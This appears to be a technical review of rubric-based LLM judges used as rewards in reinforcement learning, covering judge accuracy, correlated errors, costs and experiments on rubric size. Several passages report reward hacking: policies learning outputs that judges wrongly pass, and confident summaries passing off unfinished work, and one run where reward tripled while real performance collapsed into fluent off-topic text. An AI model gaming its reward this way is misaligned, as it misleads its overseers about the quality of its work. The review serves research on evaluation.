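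Neither reading the whole rubric at once nor grading each criterion in a separate call was clearly more accurate. Only 4 of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine datasets) showed a statistically clear difference. Reading the whole rubric at once helped Luna and Gemini by about 6 points each on essays by English learners. Separate calls helped Luna by 5.3 points on answers to general questions and Gemini by 4.5 points on assistant replies. Only the two essay results remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons. Across the other eight datasets, the average difference was at most 1.2 points for any judge.

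Individual verdicts changed much more than average accuracy. Switching methods changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's, but repeating the same whole-rubric request on a sample of the texts changed 14%, 7% and 12%, respectively.

Putting several criteria into one call affects accuracy far more on long coding trajectories than on research reports. Peng and colleagues tested this with six judges on a fifth of their benchmark. On research reports, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding trajectories, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than 15 points. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call and 31 with four, which would leave it close to guessing. The sample has few unmet coding criteria, so the size of these losses is uncertain, but their direction is consistent.

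Together, the two studies suggest that grading each criterion in a separate call, which costs more, is unnecessary for short texts but important for agent trajectories. They don't show that a finer rubric makes judges more accurate, because the separate and combined calls used the same criteria.

Evidence on the effect of splitting criteria is thinner and less consistent. Malaquias Jr. and colleagues cite Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method whose developers found that refined rubrics improved judges' accuracy. It splits coarse criteria but also removes overlapping and conflicting ones, so the improvement may not come from splitting alone. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) summarises a study by Huynh and colleagues in which grading each criterion in a separate call tended to improve agreement with humans, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

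Han and Kim also ran a preregistered experiment with five judges. In one condition, they rewrote grading guidelines as lists of sub-criteria but still asked for one score per quality, not a separate verdict on each sub-criterion. Agreement among the judges fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.56 on news summaries and from 0.38 to 0.36 on medical conversations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### When judges make the same mistakes

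Averaging many verdicts removes errors only if the errors are largely independent. Rao and Callison-Burch found strong signs that different judges' errors are not. On all seven datasets with rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On the learner essays, for example, agreement averaged 0.38 among judges and 0.18 between judges and humans.

The researchers also examined errors by Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of written reasoning. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets and checked how the three language models had rated the same cases. In 96.0% of cases they had given the same wrong rating, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Judging the whole rubric at once gave almost the same figure, 96.8%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of unclear cases, since the human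 raters had disagreed on most of them. Still, taking the median of several judges' ratings was never clearly more accurate than using the best single judge.

The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 may overlap more than they would by chance. Peng and colleagues report an overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding, which they describe as surprisingly low, but accurate judges make few errors, so independent errors would rarely coincide. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent errors would give only about 4% and 7%. The reported figures would then correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.2. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges with about that level of correlation were equivalent to only 3.5 independent ones.

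Asking one judge repeatedly has similar limits. Peng and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B for nine verdicts on each coding criterion in their sample. On a fifth of the criteria, most of its verdicts were wrong. A single verdict on these criteria was correct only 10.5% of the time, so taking a majority vote makes an error more likely.

Whether hundreds of leaves average out a judge's noise depends mainly on whether its errors on different leaves of the same attempt are correlated. The JudgeEval results show how much this matters. Suppose a judge gets 17% of verdicts wrong on a rubric with 416 equally weighted leaves. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference between two attempts is 2.6 percentage points, which is small compared with the 11 points that separated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best and worst runs on an average paper. If the correlation is just 0.1, the typical error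 rises to 17 points, and the judge could easily rank the two attempts in the wrong order.

Some errors that a judge makes across many criteria don't distort training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three judges were stricter than human experts. The judges agreed with the experts on 89 to 98% of the criteria that the experts considered unmet, but often failed criteria that the experts considered met. Strictness doesn't distort GRPO's comparison of rollouts if it affects every rollout in a group equally, but errors that depend on how a rollout presents its work do distort it. If a confident summary convinces the judge that unfinished work is done, the judge may repeat that mistake on every criterion added about that work.

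Judges can agree with each other and still make such errors. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the clauses on which their judges disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 but didn't detectably change their agreement with human experts. A developer who tunes a rubric until two judges give the same verdicts could therefore end up with a reward that is more consistent but no more accurate.

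### Whether better judges need less detail

Starace and colleagues expect more reliable judges to work with less finely divided rubrics, which would take less work to write. In an experiment meant to cut grading costs, they merged all criteria below a certain depth of the rubric tree and had the judge give each merged branch a score between 0 and 1. For one submission, merging everything below the third level gave nearly the same total as grading every leaf. They call the result preliminary and mention other cases where the method worked poorly. Similar totals also don't guarantee similar verdicts, since errors in different branches can cancel out.

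Shan and Shao write in their survey that smaller judges may need more precise criteria, while larger ones can tolerate coarser ones. They cite *EvoLM* (2026), in which a model learns to write rubrics that help a fixed judge tell better responses from worse ones. The experiment used judges with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 22.1% with the smallest judge to 67.6% with a 14-billion-parameter one. But the trained policy performed best with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, averaging 69.3% on a set of other benchmarks, compared with 66.5% to 69.0% with the larger judges.

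The paper suggests, as a possible explanation, that larger judges tolerate vague criteria and so put less pressure on the rubric writer to be precise. But the differences in performance are small, and even the smallest judge, which could barely apply a rubric, led to a policy score of 67.9%. The survey's rule about judge size therefore rests on an interpretation of these results, not on a direct comparison of coarse and fine rubrics.

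RuVerBench gives the rule some support, because more exact instructions helped two of the weaker judges on coding. With a stricter prompt to pass a criterion only if the agent explicitly and completely satisfied it, balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, but fell by 9.2 for the stronger Kimi K2.6. The same pattern did not appear on research reports, and the prompt changed the standard of proof without splitting any criterion.

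Splitting criteria into smaller ones doesn't make a weak judge reliable. In JudgeEval, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.59 on very fine leaf criteria, while o1 scored 0.84 on the same ones. In RuVerBench, Qwen3.5-9B's balanced accuracy on coding verdicts was below 75%, even though each criterion contained a single condition. Both results suggest that a judge must first be able to find and understand the evidence.

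The scoring rule also affects whether splitting a requirement improves grading. Suppose an attempt satisfies a requirement with four parts, and a judge grading the requirement as a whole passes it 80% of the time. After splitting, the judge passes each part 90% of the time, independently of the others. If all four parts must pass, the attempt passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), down from 80%. With an equally weighted sum, the average score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and its standard deviation falls from 0.40 to 0.15. If the judge's errors on the four parts always occur together, the average still rises to 0.9, but the standard deviation falls only to 0.30.

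A proper test would have weak and strong judges grade the same attempts using both a coarse and a fine version of each criterion. JudgeEval comes closest because it includes merged branches for one submission. RuVerBench can't provide this test because it excludes criteria that combine several conditions. For now, the PaperBench argument is plausible for strong judges, but developers can't use it to decide how many leaves a particular judge needs.

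### Accuracy on outputs the judge has shaped

Nearly all these studies measure accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, but in training the policy changes in response to the judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly passes a certain kind of answer, the policy may learn to produce more answers of that kind. A judge that is right 90% of the time before training may therefore be much less accurate on the policy's later outputs, even though the judge hasn't changed. Starace and colleagues call for tests with submissions designed to deceive the judge, but JudgeEval contains only ordinary partial replications.

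*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) is a partial exception. Two of its authors checked the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, on 100 responses the policy produced between steps 20 and 200. They agreed with the judge on 89.3% of 664 criteria (kappa 0.76). This is encouraging, but the figure pools ten stages of training, so agreement could have declined towards the end. The responses were also to reasoning problems, not agent tasks. On RuVerBench's coding trajectories, the same judge had a balanced accuracy of only 72.3%, before any policy had trained against it.

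## What fine-grained grading costs

A detailed rubric costs money because someone has to write the criteria for each task, a judge has to apply them to every attempt, and someone has to recheck the criteria and the grading when the tasks, the judge or the policy changes. The price of each grade matters much more in training, which grades the same tasks repeatedly, than in a benchmark, which grades each model only a few times.

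### Writing the criteria

Writing the rubric and addendum for each paper in PaperBench took Starace and colleagues many tens of hours, spread over several weeks. They contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help. They also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality, so a larger budget alone would not quickly produce a thousand more rubrics.

Most figures for other expert rubrics are lower, though they cover different work. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial workflows, took about 1,200 person-hours for 20 scenes, including finding and anonymising cases, assembling files and writing reference answers. That is about 60 hours per scene, or 10 per task, since six tasks share each rubric. *FinProBench* (2026), which tests financial agents, reports about 4 hours for one task's rubric, with a median of 43 criteria. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical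 AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months producing 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each.

If "many tens of hours" means 40, each leaf criterion in PaperBench took just under 6 minutes to write, as did each criterion in FinProBench. On these rough figures, writing time grows about in proportion to the number of criteria.

Part of the time goes into testing criteria on the judge. For ComplexConstraints, Mehta and colleagues had each criterion's writer grade a reference response by hand and compare the result with the judge's verdict. If the two differed because the wording was ambiguous, the writer revised the criterion. The writer then edited the response so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the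 writer defined the term more narrowly. A second expert then reviewed the work, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

Reusing criteria saves most of this effort. FinProBench first writes criteria for a professional role and then adapts them to individual tasks, with each task inheriting 60 to 70% of them. This cut the time per task from about 4 hours to about 35 minutes. In training, though, once a policy reliably meets a criterion shared by many tasks, that criterion no longer helps distinguish better attempts from worse ones on any of those tasks.

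### What generated rubrics save and lose

Chen and colleagues say the prohibitive cost of having experts write rubrics prompted the move to automatic generation. In the clinical study, OpenAI's o3 wrote 823 rubrics for about $14, or $0.02 each, while a clinician's rubric cost about $29.50 at $100 an hour.

Having a model study the task before it writes the criteria costs more, but still very little. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a project's code and wrote weighted pass-or-fail criteria for repairing a bug. Across 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the median rubric cost $0.25 and the most expensive cost $0.61. On tasks with both successful and failed repairs, the rubrics scored a successful repair above a failed one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

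These rubrics are somewhat unfair to unusual solutions. Correct repairs that resembled the official one scored 0.87 on average, while correct repairs written differently scored 0.78, even though the agent never saw the official repair and was instructed to accept any correct approach. For one bug in the web framework Django, a criterion required the repair to use a particular internal variable, although the bug report only described the behaviour to fix. In a GRPO group, such a criterion gives a lower advantage to a rollout that solves the problem another way.

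Mehta and colleagues had experts write the rubrics because generated ones tend to miss what a user means. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, but a literal rubric would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary.

Long rubrics are harder to generate. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 could not reliably write a whole PaperBench rubric, and that people found a generated rubric of that size hard to review. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) divides the work between experts, who write reusable guidance, and agents, which write and review each rubric in long sessions. Its rubrics agreed with expert scoring about as closely as those of the best competing generator and stated the expected value for more criteria, but they took more time and money than rubrics from a single model call.

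Asking a generator for more criteria may not help. Gerek and colleagues compared rubrics of different lengths on 44 tasks from one software project. On a pairwise measure of how well the rubrics separated successful from failed repairs, those averaging 22.8 criteria scored 75.4% and those averaging 10.4 scored 75.1%. The tasks were small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### The price of one grade

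The PaperBench judge, o3-mini, used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per submission, which cost $66 in March 2025. With an average of 416 leaves to grade, that is about 120,000 input tokens and 16 cents per leaf. The total is high because the judge rereads the paper and the submission's files for every leaf.

Starace and colleagues estimate that human grading takes 12 hours of expert work, or $1,200 at $100 an hour. Their estimate may be too low, since they also say that grading by hand took tens of hours per paper. A stronger judge, o1, would have cost $830 per submission and was barely more accurate.

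Starace and colleagues tried two ways to make grading cheaper. The first is a code-only variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which costs about $10 per submission to grade. It needs no GPU, and they expect attempts to take half as long, which would cut the cost of running o1 on all 20 papers from $8,000 to $4,000. But o1's Code-Dev scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with its full PaperBench scores, and newer models already pass most of the leaf criteria that Code-Dev keeps.

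The second is pruning, in which the judge grades whole branches instead of their leaves. Pruning at depth 3 cut the cost tenfold, which would bring the average price down to roughly $7, with little change in the total score. This result comes from one submission, a replication of a reinforcement-learning paper whose rubric has 361 leaves, so it can't show whether pruned grades would rank eight attempts at the same paper correctly.

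### One call or many

Grading each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by a smaller factor than the number of calls. In their September 2026 study, Rao and Callison-Burch sent 5,003 requests to grade criteria one at a time and 1,021 to grade whole rubrics, a ratio of 4.9. At list prices, the separate calls cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.56 times with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The ratio of the amounts actually billed for DeepSeek was 1.23, partly because the routing service used different providers for the two runs.

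The main reason is that output tokens made up more than half of the cost, and a judge reasons and writes an explanation for each criterion either way. Prompt caching also helped, because a provider can store the opening of a prompt and charge less when a later request begins with the same text. Luna's cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, and DeepSeek's costs a fiftieth. Without caching, Luna's ratio would have been 2.36.

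Caching works only up to the first difference between two prompts. In this study, each request gave the instructions, then the criterion, then the text to grade. The provider could therefore cache the instructions, but it charged for the text again with every criterion. Putting the text before the criterion would have let the provider cache the text too, which saves little on a short essay but a lot on an agent's log of 50,000 tokens.

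When a judge reads the whole rubric at once, the length of the work being graded affects the cost more than the number of criteria does. Gerek and colleagues paid a median of $0.0052 for GPT-5.4 to grade one repair. Among repairs of similar length, grading with 12 or more criteria cost only $0.0012 to $0.0017 more than grading with 9 or fewer.

More model calls don't guarantee better grades. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to judge whether an agent had completed a task on a phone, computer or website. All four used the same small Qwen model and up to ten screenshots from each of 1,409 attempts.

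| Method | Calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt | Seconds per attempt | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 1.00 | 16,600 | 1.46 | 80.8 |
| AdaptRubric | 3.00 | 19,100 | 1.56 | 84.2 |
| ZeroGUI | 3.98 | 71,100 | 2.20 | 83.0 |
| OS-Themis | 15.25 | 173,000 | 3.78 | 76.5 |

OS-Themis, which verifies an attempt in many steps, used the most calls and was the least accurate with this model, though it did much better with some larger ones. AdaptRubric, Xiong and colleagues' own method, combines a stored rubric for the type of task with at most two checks written for the specific instruction. At these speeds, grading 32 attempts would take about 50 seconds with AdaptRubric and two minutes with OS-Themis, and the training hardware may sit idle meanwhile.

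### The bill for a training run

Suppose a developer trains on PaperBench-style tasks with 64 tasks per step and 8 rollouts per task. Each step produces 512 submissions, which need about 213,000 verdicts. At $66 per submission, grading costs $33,792 a step and about $10.1 million over 300 steps.

The attempts would cost more than the grading. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt by o1 costs $400 in model fees, about six times the cost of grading it. Over 300 steps, the attempts would cost about $61 million and take at least 150 days, because each step has to wait for its 12-hour attempts to finish. A developer training its own model pays for hardware instead of these fees, so its costs could be quite different. PaperBench also has only 20 papers, so even one step would need 44 more rubrics.

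At the same $33 an hour, grading costs more than the attempt if the attempt lasts less than two hours. Attempts that short are realistic, since o1's scores mostly stopped rising after the first hour.

At current prices, the same grading can be much cheaper or more expensive. The table applies prices reported by Rao and Callison-Burch and by Gerek and colleagues to the original 50 million input and 2 million output tokens. The cached figures assume that 80% of the input comes from the cache, about the share Luna reached with separate calls. They exclude cache storage fees.

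| Judge | One grade, no caching | One grade, 80% cached | 300 steps, no caching | 300 steps, 80% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, March 2025 | $66 | – | $10.1 million | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $8.70 | $2.82 | $1.3 million | $0.4 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $12.40 | $5.20 | $1.9 million | $0.8 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $124 | $52 | $19.0 million | $8.0 million |
| GPT-5.4 | $155 | $65 | $23.8 million | $10.0 million |

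Actual bills would differ because models use different amounts of reasoning. Still, the two most expensive judges here were also the two most accurate models on coding trajectories in RuVerBench, and without caching they cost about twice as much as o3-mini did in 2025. Similarly, *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen, but benchmarks have become more expensive to run because people use larger models that reason for longer.

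Whether a cheap judge is good enough depends on the task. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), grading a proof cost $0.0016 with GPT-OSS-120B and $0.162 with Claude Opus 4.7, and the cheaper model was no worse at deciding whether a proof passed. But on RuVerBench's coding trajectories, GPT-OSS-120B was 8 points less accurate than Claude Opus 4.7.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that the classifier Jev costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, and is 1.7 points less accurate on public tests. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev only on short texts, so its accuracy on long agent logs is unknown.

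### When grading costs more than the attempt

Most agent tasks are much shorter than replicating a paper. Take an attempt of 50 steps that leaves a log of 50,000 tokens, 15,000 of them written by the policy. Suppose the policy and the judge both cost as much as Luna, at $0.20 per million input tokens, $0.02 if cached, and $1.20 per million output tokens. The policy rereads its earlier work from the cache at every step, so the attempt costs about 5.3 cents. If the judge writes 500 tokens per verdict, grading costs:

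| Criteria | Separate calls, no caching | Separate calls, log cached | One call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.04 | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| 20 | $0.21 | $0.04 | $0.02 |
| 100 | $1.06 | $0.17 | $0.07 |
| 500 | $5.30 | $0.81 | $0.31 |

Grading costs more than the attempt with 6 or more criteria if the log isn't cached, 28 or more if it is, and 72 or more if a single call grades them all. The single call is cheapest, but judges lost a lot of accuracy when they graded several criteria at once on long coding trajectories, so caching looks like the better way to save money. A stronger judge lowers all three thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs ten times as much per token as Luna, so even one verdict would cost twice as much as the attempt.

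Attempts by the strongest models can still cost far more than 5 cents. According to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), running one model on the OSWorld benchmark's more than 300 computer tasks can cost thousands of dollars.

With 20 criteria per task and a cached log, a training run of 300 steps with 512 rollouts each would cost about $8,100 for the rollouts and $6,300 for grading, excluding the cost of updating the model. Writing the rubrics could cost far more than both combined. If the run uses 1,000 tasks and experts need 6 minutes per criterion, the writing would take 2,000 hours and cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. An agent could write the same number of rubrics for about $250 at Gerek and colleagues' median price. If experts write the rubrics, their time is the main cost of making them finer for short tasks with a cheap judge. With 500 criteria per task, grading would cost about $124,000 and expert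 writing $5 million.

### Keeping the criteria and the judge up to date

Changing the judge can invalidate a rubric's testing, because its authors adjusted the wording to how one model read it. The 1,000 training prompts of ComplexConstraints have roughly 19,000 criteria. Repeating both of Mehta and colleagues' checks with a new judge would take about 38,000 verdicts and cost around $14 at the average price Rao and Callison-Burch paid for Luna. At 5 minutes per criterion, repeating the human part would take almost 1,600 hours. A developer who keeps the reference responses and their edited versions can avoid most of that human work by sending people only the criteria the new judge gets wrong.

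A judge can also change without the developer replacing it. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that most of the model names they used don't specify a fixed version, so the same request may later get a different verdict. If this happens during a training run, the reward changes too. An open model that the developer hosts avoids this problem.

The criteria need replacing as the policy learns to meet them, and each replacement takes as much work to write and test as the original. The hand-graded examples used to check the judge also become outdated, because the policy's work changes during training. Starace and colleagues estimate that grading one PaperBench submission by hand takes 12 hours. At that rate, grading five new attempts would take 60 hours and cost $6,000, while running the o3-mini judge on them would cost $330.

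## Controlled experiments on the number and fineness of criteria

A controlled experiment on rubrics keeps the tasks, the starting model and the training method the same and changes only the criteria. Several papers from 2026 come close, but most changed both the number of criteria and what they checked.

### Four rubric sizes on one model

Mei, Gu and colleagues ran the most direct test of rubric size in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, DR-Rubric, an agent researches each question before anyone grades an answer to it, searching for up to ten rounds and noting relevant facts and common mistakes. A model then turns the notes into equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria. The reward is the share of criteria that a response meets.

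For the size test, they started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already learned the search format from 1,000 example transcripts. The model wrote its own rubrics for 1,000 training questions, and they trained it on those questions using GRPO with a group size of four. They ran this with four rubric-size settings. The agentic average in the table covers three tests of search and report writing, and the expert-reasoning average covers three multiple-choice exams (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMLU).

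| Criteria requested | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | Agentic average | Expert-reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| 5–8 | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| 15–25 | 62.2 | 37.3 | 36.7 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| 25–30 | 70.3 | 41.7 | 36.3 | 49.4 | 69.9 |
| 40–50 | 71.9 | 41.6 | 38.3 | 50.6 | 69.0 |

Agentic performance does not improve monotonically with the size of the rubric, contrary to what Mei and colleagues write. The average falls by 3.3 points at the second size, leaving the model 3 points worse than before training, and then rises at each of the next two sizes. An 8-point drop on ResearchQA accounts for most of the fall.

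On the exams, the shortest rubrics raised the average score by 4 points, while the three longer settings raised it by about 1 point or less. Mei and colleagues suggest that short rubrics concentrate the reward on logical precision. The multiple-choice exams also differ greatly from the training questions, which called for long answers graded by the rubrics.

The sizes in the table are settings given to the rubric writer, and the rubrics may not have followed them. The 5–8 row has the same scores on all six tests as another run in the paper, so the two are probably the same run. That run's rubrics averaged 10.5 criteria. The settings also changed how many topics a rubric covered, from 2–4 at the smallest size to 15–20 at the largest.

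### Whether a 1.9-point gain is more than noise

The longest rubrics beat the shortest by 1.9 points on the agentic average. Mei and colleagues report one result per rubric length and no repeated runs with different random seeds, so their results don't show how much the average would vary by chance.

Two other experiments in the paper give a rough idea of whether the 1.9-point difference is real. The first used the same rubrics to train from two different starting points, and did this for two sets of rubrics. For each set, the agentic averages of the two runs differed by only 0.3 points, although scores on single tests differed by up to 3 points. The second evaluated one trained model on samples of up to 100, 400 and 800 questions per test, and the model's agentic average ranged from 48.6 to 49.7. By these measures the 1.9-point difference looks real, and training with the longest rubrics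 gave higher scores on all three agentic tests.

The four runs don't establish that longer rubrics train better search agents, because the average fell by 3.3 points at the second size, 15–25 criteria. If that drop was due to chance, the 1.9-point rise could be too. If it wasn't, rubrics of that size made the model worse, and something other than the number of criteria was affecting the results.

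The exam result is somewhat firmer. With 400 questions per exam, the standard error of each expert-reasoning average is about 1.3 points, so the 3.8-point gap between the shortest and longest rubrics is about twice the standard error of the difference. The shortest rubrics also produced the highest score on each of the three exams. These standard errors account for the choice of exam questions but not for variation between training runs.

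### Who wrote the rubric

Mei and colleagues also kept the training setup fixed and changed the source of the rubrics. One source was the criteria that benchmark builders had written for evaluation, which came with the training questions.

| Source of the rubrics | Criteria per rubric | Agentic average | Expert-reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own criteria | 8.9 | 51.0 | 68.9 |
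| GPT-5 | 24.4 or 11.4 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 10.8 | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, first round | 10.5 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, third round | 10.0 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

The benchmarks' own criteria were not the best training signal, even though they were closest to how some of the tests are graded. The evidence is weak on the agentic tests, where GPT-5's rubrics led by only 0.3 points. On the exams, Gemini's rubrics led by 3.1 points, and training on the benchmarks' criteria left the model's score almost unchanged. Criteria written to measure a model can therefore work adequately as a reward, but other criteria can work better.

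At about 10 criteria per rubric, replacing the policy's first-round rubrics with Gemini's raised the agentic average by 2.4 points, more than the gain from requesting 40–50 criteria instead of 5–8.

The paper gives two averages for the length of GPT-5's rubrics. The higher one comes from counting bulleted lines. Nearly all of these rubrics contain scales that run from basic to exceptional, so this method may count each level of a scale as a separate criterion. Comparisons of rubric length across papers are unreliable for the same reason.

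### When the policy keeps writing its own rubrics

In what Mei and colleagues call bootstrapping, the trained policy writes new rubrics, trains on them, and repeats the cycle. Over three rounds with the 8-billion-parameter model, the number of criteria hardly changed, but the share of rubrics with a numerical threshold, such as a minimum dose, rose from 4% to about 40%. The agentic average rose by less than 1 point, and the expert-reasoning average ended where it began after a dip in the second round. Making the criteria more exact while keeping their number nearly constant therefore made little difference to scores in this experiment.

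Early rubrics could also be wrong. One first-round rubric rewarded answers that recommended overlapping warfarin with a newer anticoagulant, which conflicts with standard practice. The second-round rubric for the same question did not contain this error.

They then continued the cycle on a 30-billion-parameter model to see when it would fail.

| Round | Average reward during training | Agentic average | Share of extreme rewards |
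|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.19 | Not measurable | 77% |

By the fourth round, the reward had nearly tripled while the agentic average had fallen by more than half. The model wrote fluent text that had little to do with the question. In the fifth round, one very large update at step 20 made the model produce four nearly identical rollouts for each question. The rubrics still had many separate criteria, but they could no longer distinguish between the rollouts, so every group had zero variance and learning stopped.

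Mei and colleagues propose an early-warning rule that stops training when the share of rollouts scoring 0 or at least 0.99 (last column) exceeds both 15% and twice its value in the previous round. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the rule would have stopped training after round 3, one round before the collapse. They say it also works on a 14-billion-parameter model, but by their own figures the share there rose only from 2.6% to about 6%, well below the 15% threshold. The rule would therefore not have stopped training when performance began to fall.

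### Breaking ties between search attempts

DR-Rubric doesn't measure ties, but *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer questions by searching the web, with eight rollouts per question. The basic reward was the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, with a penalty for bad formatting. Rollouts for the same question often tie on this reward.

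ARBOR adds a score for how the agent searched. A model compares better and worse rollouts for the same question and drafts criteria that might explain the difference. It then merges similar drafts into criteria that apply to any question. The most frequently used criterion rewards identifying a person or thing by its standard name before searching for facts about it.

A draft criterion enters this process only if its scores vary among the rollouts it was based on and are not negatively correlated with the correctness of the answers. The system later removes a general criterion if it stops separating rollouts or its scores become negatively correlated with correctness. It keeps at most six general criteria and uses two at each training step. A judge applies them by comparing pairs of rollouts, and the system adds the result to the basic reward with a weight of 0.1.

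| Model | All-wrong ties, before and after rubric scoring | All ties, before and after | Accuracy with GRPO alone | Accuracy with ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14.7% → 6.0% | 44.5% → 30.4% | 55.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.3% → 5.6% | 40.7% → 23.4% | 56.9% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.3% → 6.6% | 48.0% → 32.5% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

Rubric scoring produced differing rewards within 32 to 42% of the tied groups. It broke the tie in 54 to 61% of all-wrong groups, but in only 18 to 31% of all-correct groups, which were more common.

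Task success also rose by 2.0 to 4.2 points on average over four sets of questions. The gains were nearly the same under a judge that came from another company and was not used in training. ARBOR also beat DAPO, which discards tied groups, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. Liu and colleagues averaged five evaluation runs for each model, which reduces evaluation noise but not differences between training runs. The test sets are small, with 725 questions in total, but the gain appeared at all three model sizes.

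Breaking ties can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also tried rubrics of 5 to 10 criteria written separately for each question, in the style of Gunjal and colleagues. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points for the smallest model, stayed the same for the middle one and fell by 4.1 points for the largest. So two shared criteria did better than several specific ones. But the setup with specific rubrics also differed in other ways, because the writer of the rubrics never saw any rollouts and the judge gave each rollout one overall rating instead of comparing pairs.

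The quality of the rubric score matters most in groups where every rollout previously earned the same reward, because the score is then the only source of variation. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation in these groups, the weight of 0.1 cancels, and poor criteria would harm training as much as good criteria would help it.

### Splitting criteria until they separate responses

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, propose a procedure that splits a criterion only when it fails to tell responses apart. They work at Meta and call the procedure recursive rubric decomposition, or RRD. It runs as follows:

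1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four from each of two strong models, and proposes criteria.
2. A judge checks which responses meet each criterion. If more than two do, the criterion is too broad, and the model proposes two narrower ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. It also removes any that contradict or largely repeat another criterion.
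4. The cycle repeats until the filter has rejected 15 proposals.
5. The final weights reduce the influence of criteria that tend to pass and fail together.

The justification is a limit on how often the total score prefers the worse of two responses. For *m* equally good criteria with equal weights, the probability is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

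where μ is how strongly each criterion favours the better response, σ is its noise and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. The second fraction is the effective number of criteria, as in the earlier formula for judging noise. The formula also requires every criterion to favour the better response on average, which is why the procedure filters as well as splits.

The weights in the last step are Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>**1**, where Σ holds the covariances between the criteria and **1** is a column of ones. If four criteria always agree with one another and are unrelated to the rest, each gets half the normal weight, so together they count as two criteria instead of one. The method therefore reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

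Shen and colleagues first tested the rubrics for judging on two benchmarks: JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the better response in each of 350 difficult pairs, and PPE, which has 10,200 pairs that people had compared. They then used the rubrics to train models on 4,000 chat prompts and tested those models on general tasks (BiGGen Bench) and on the harder part of HealthBench.

| Rubric | JudgeBench, GPT-4o as judge | PPE, GPT-4o as judge | BiGGen Bench, trained Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard, trained Qwen3-4B |
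|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | – | – |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 81.3 | 60.1 |
| RRD, weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 60.9 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 61.7 |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 12.7 points compared with using no rubric, and Llama 3.1 405B's by 15.9 points. Both models fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute the drops to generic criteria that distract the judge. Ties could also have contributed if the researchers counted them as errors, since two responses that meet the same number of broad criteria get the same score.

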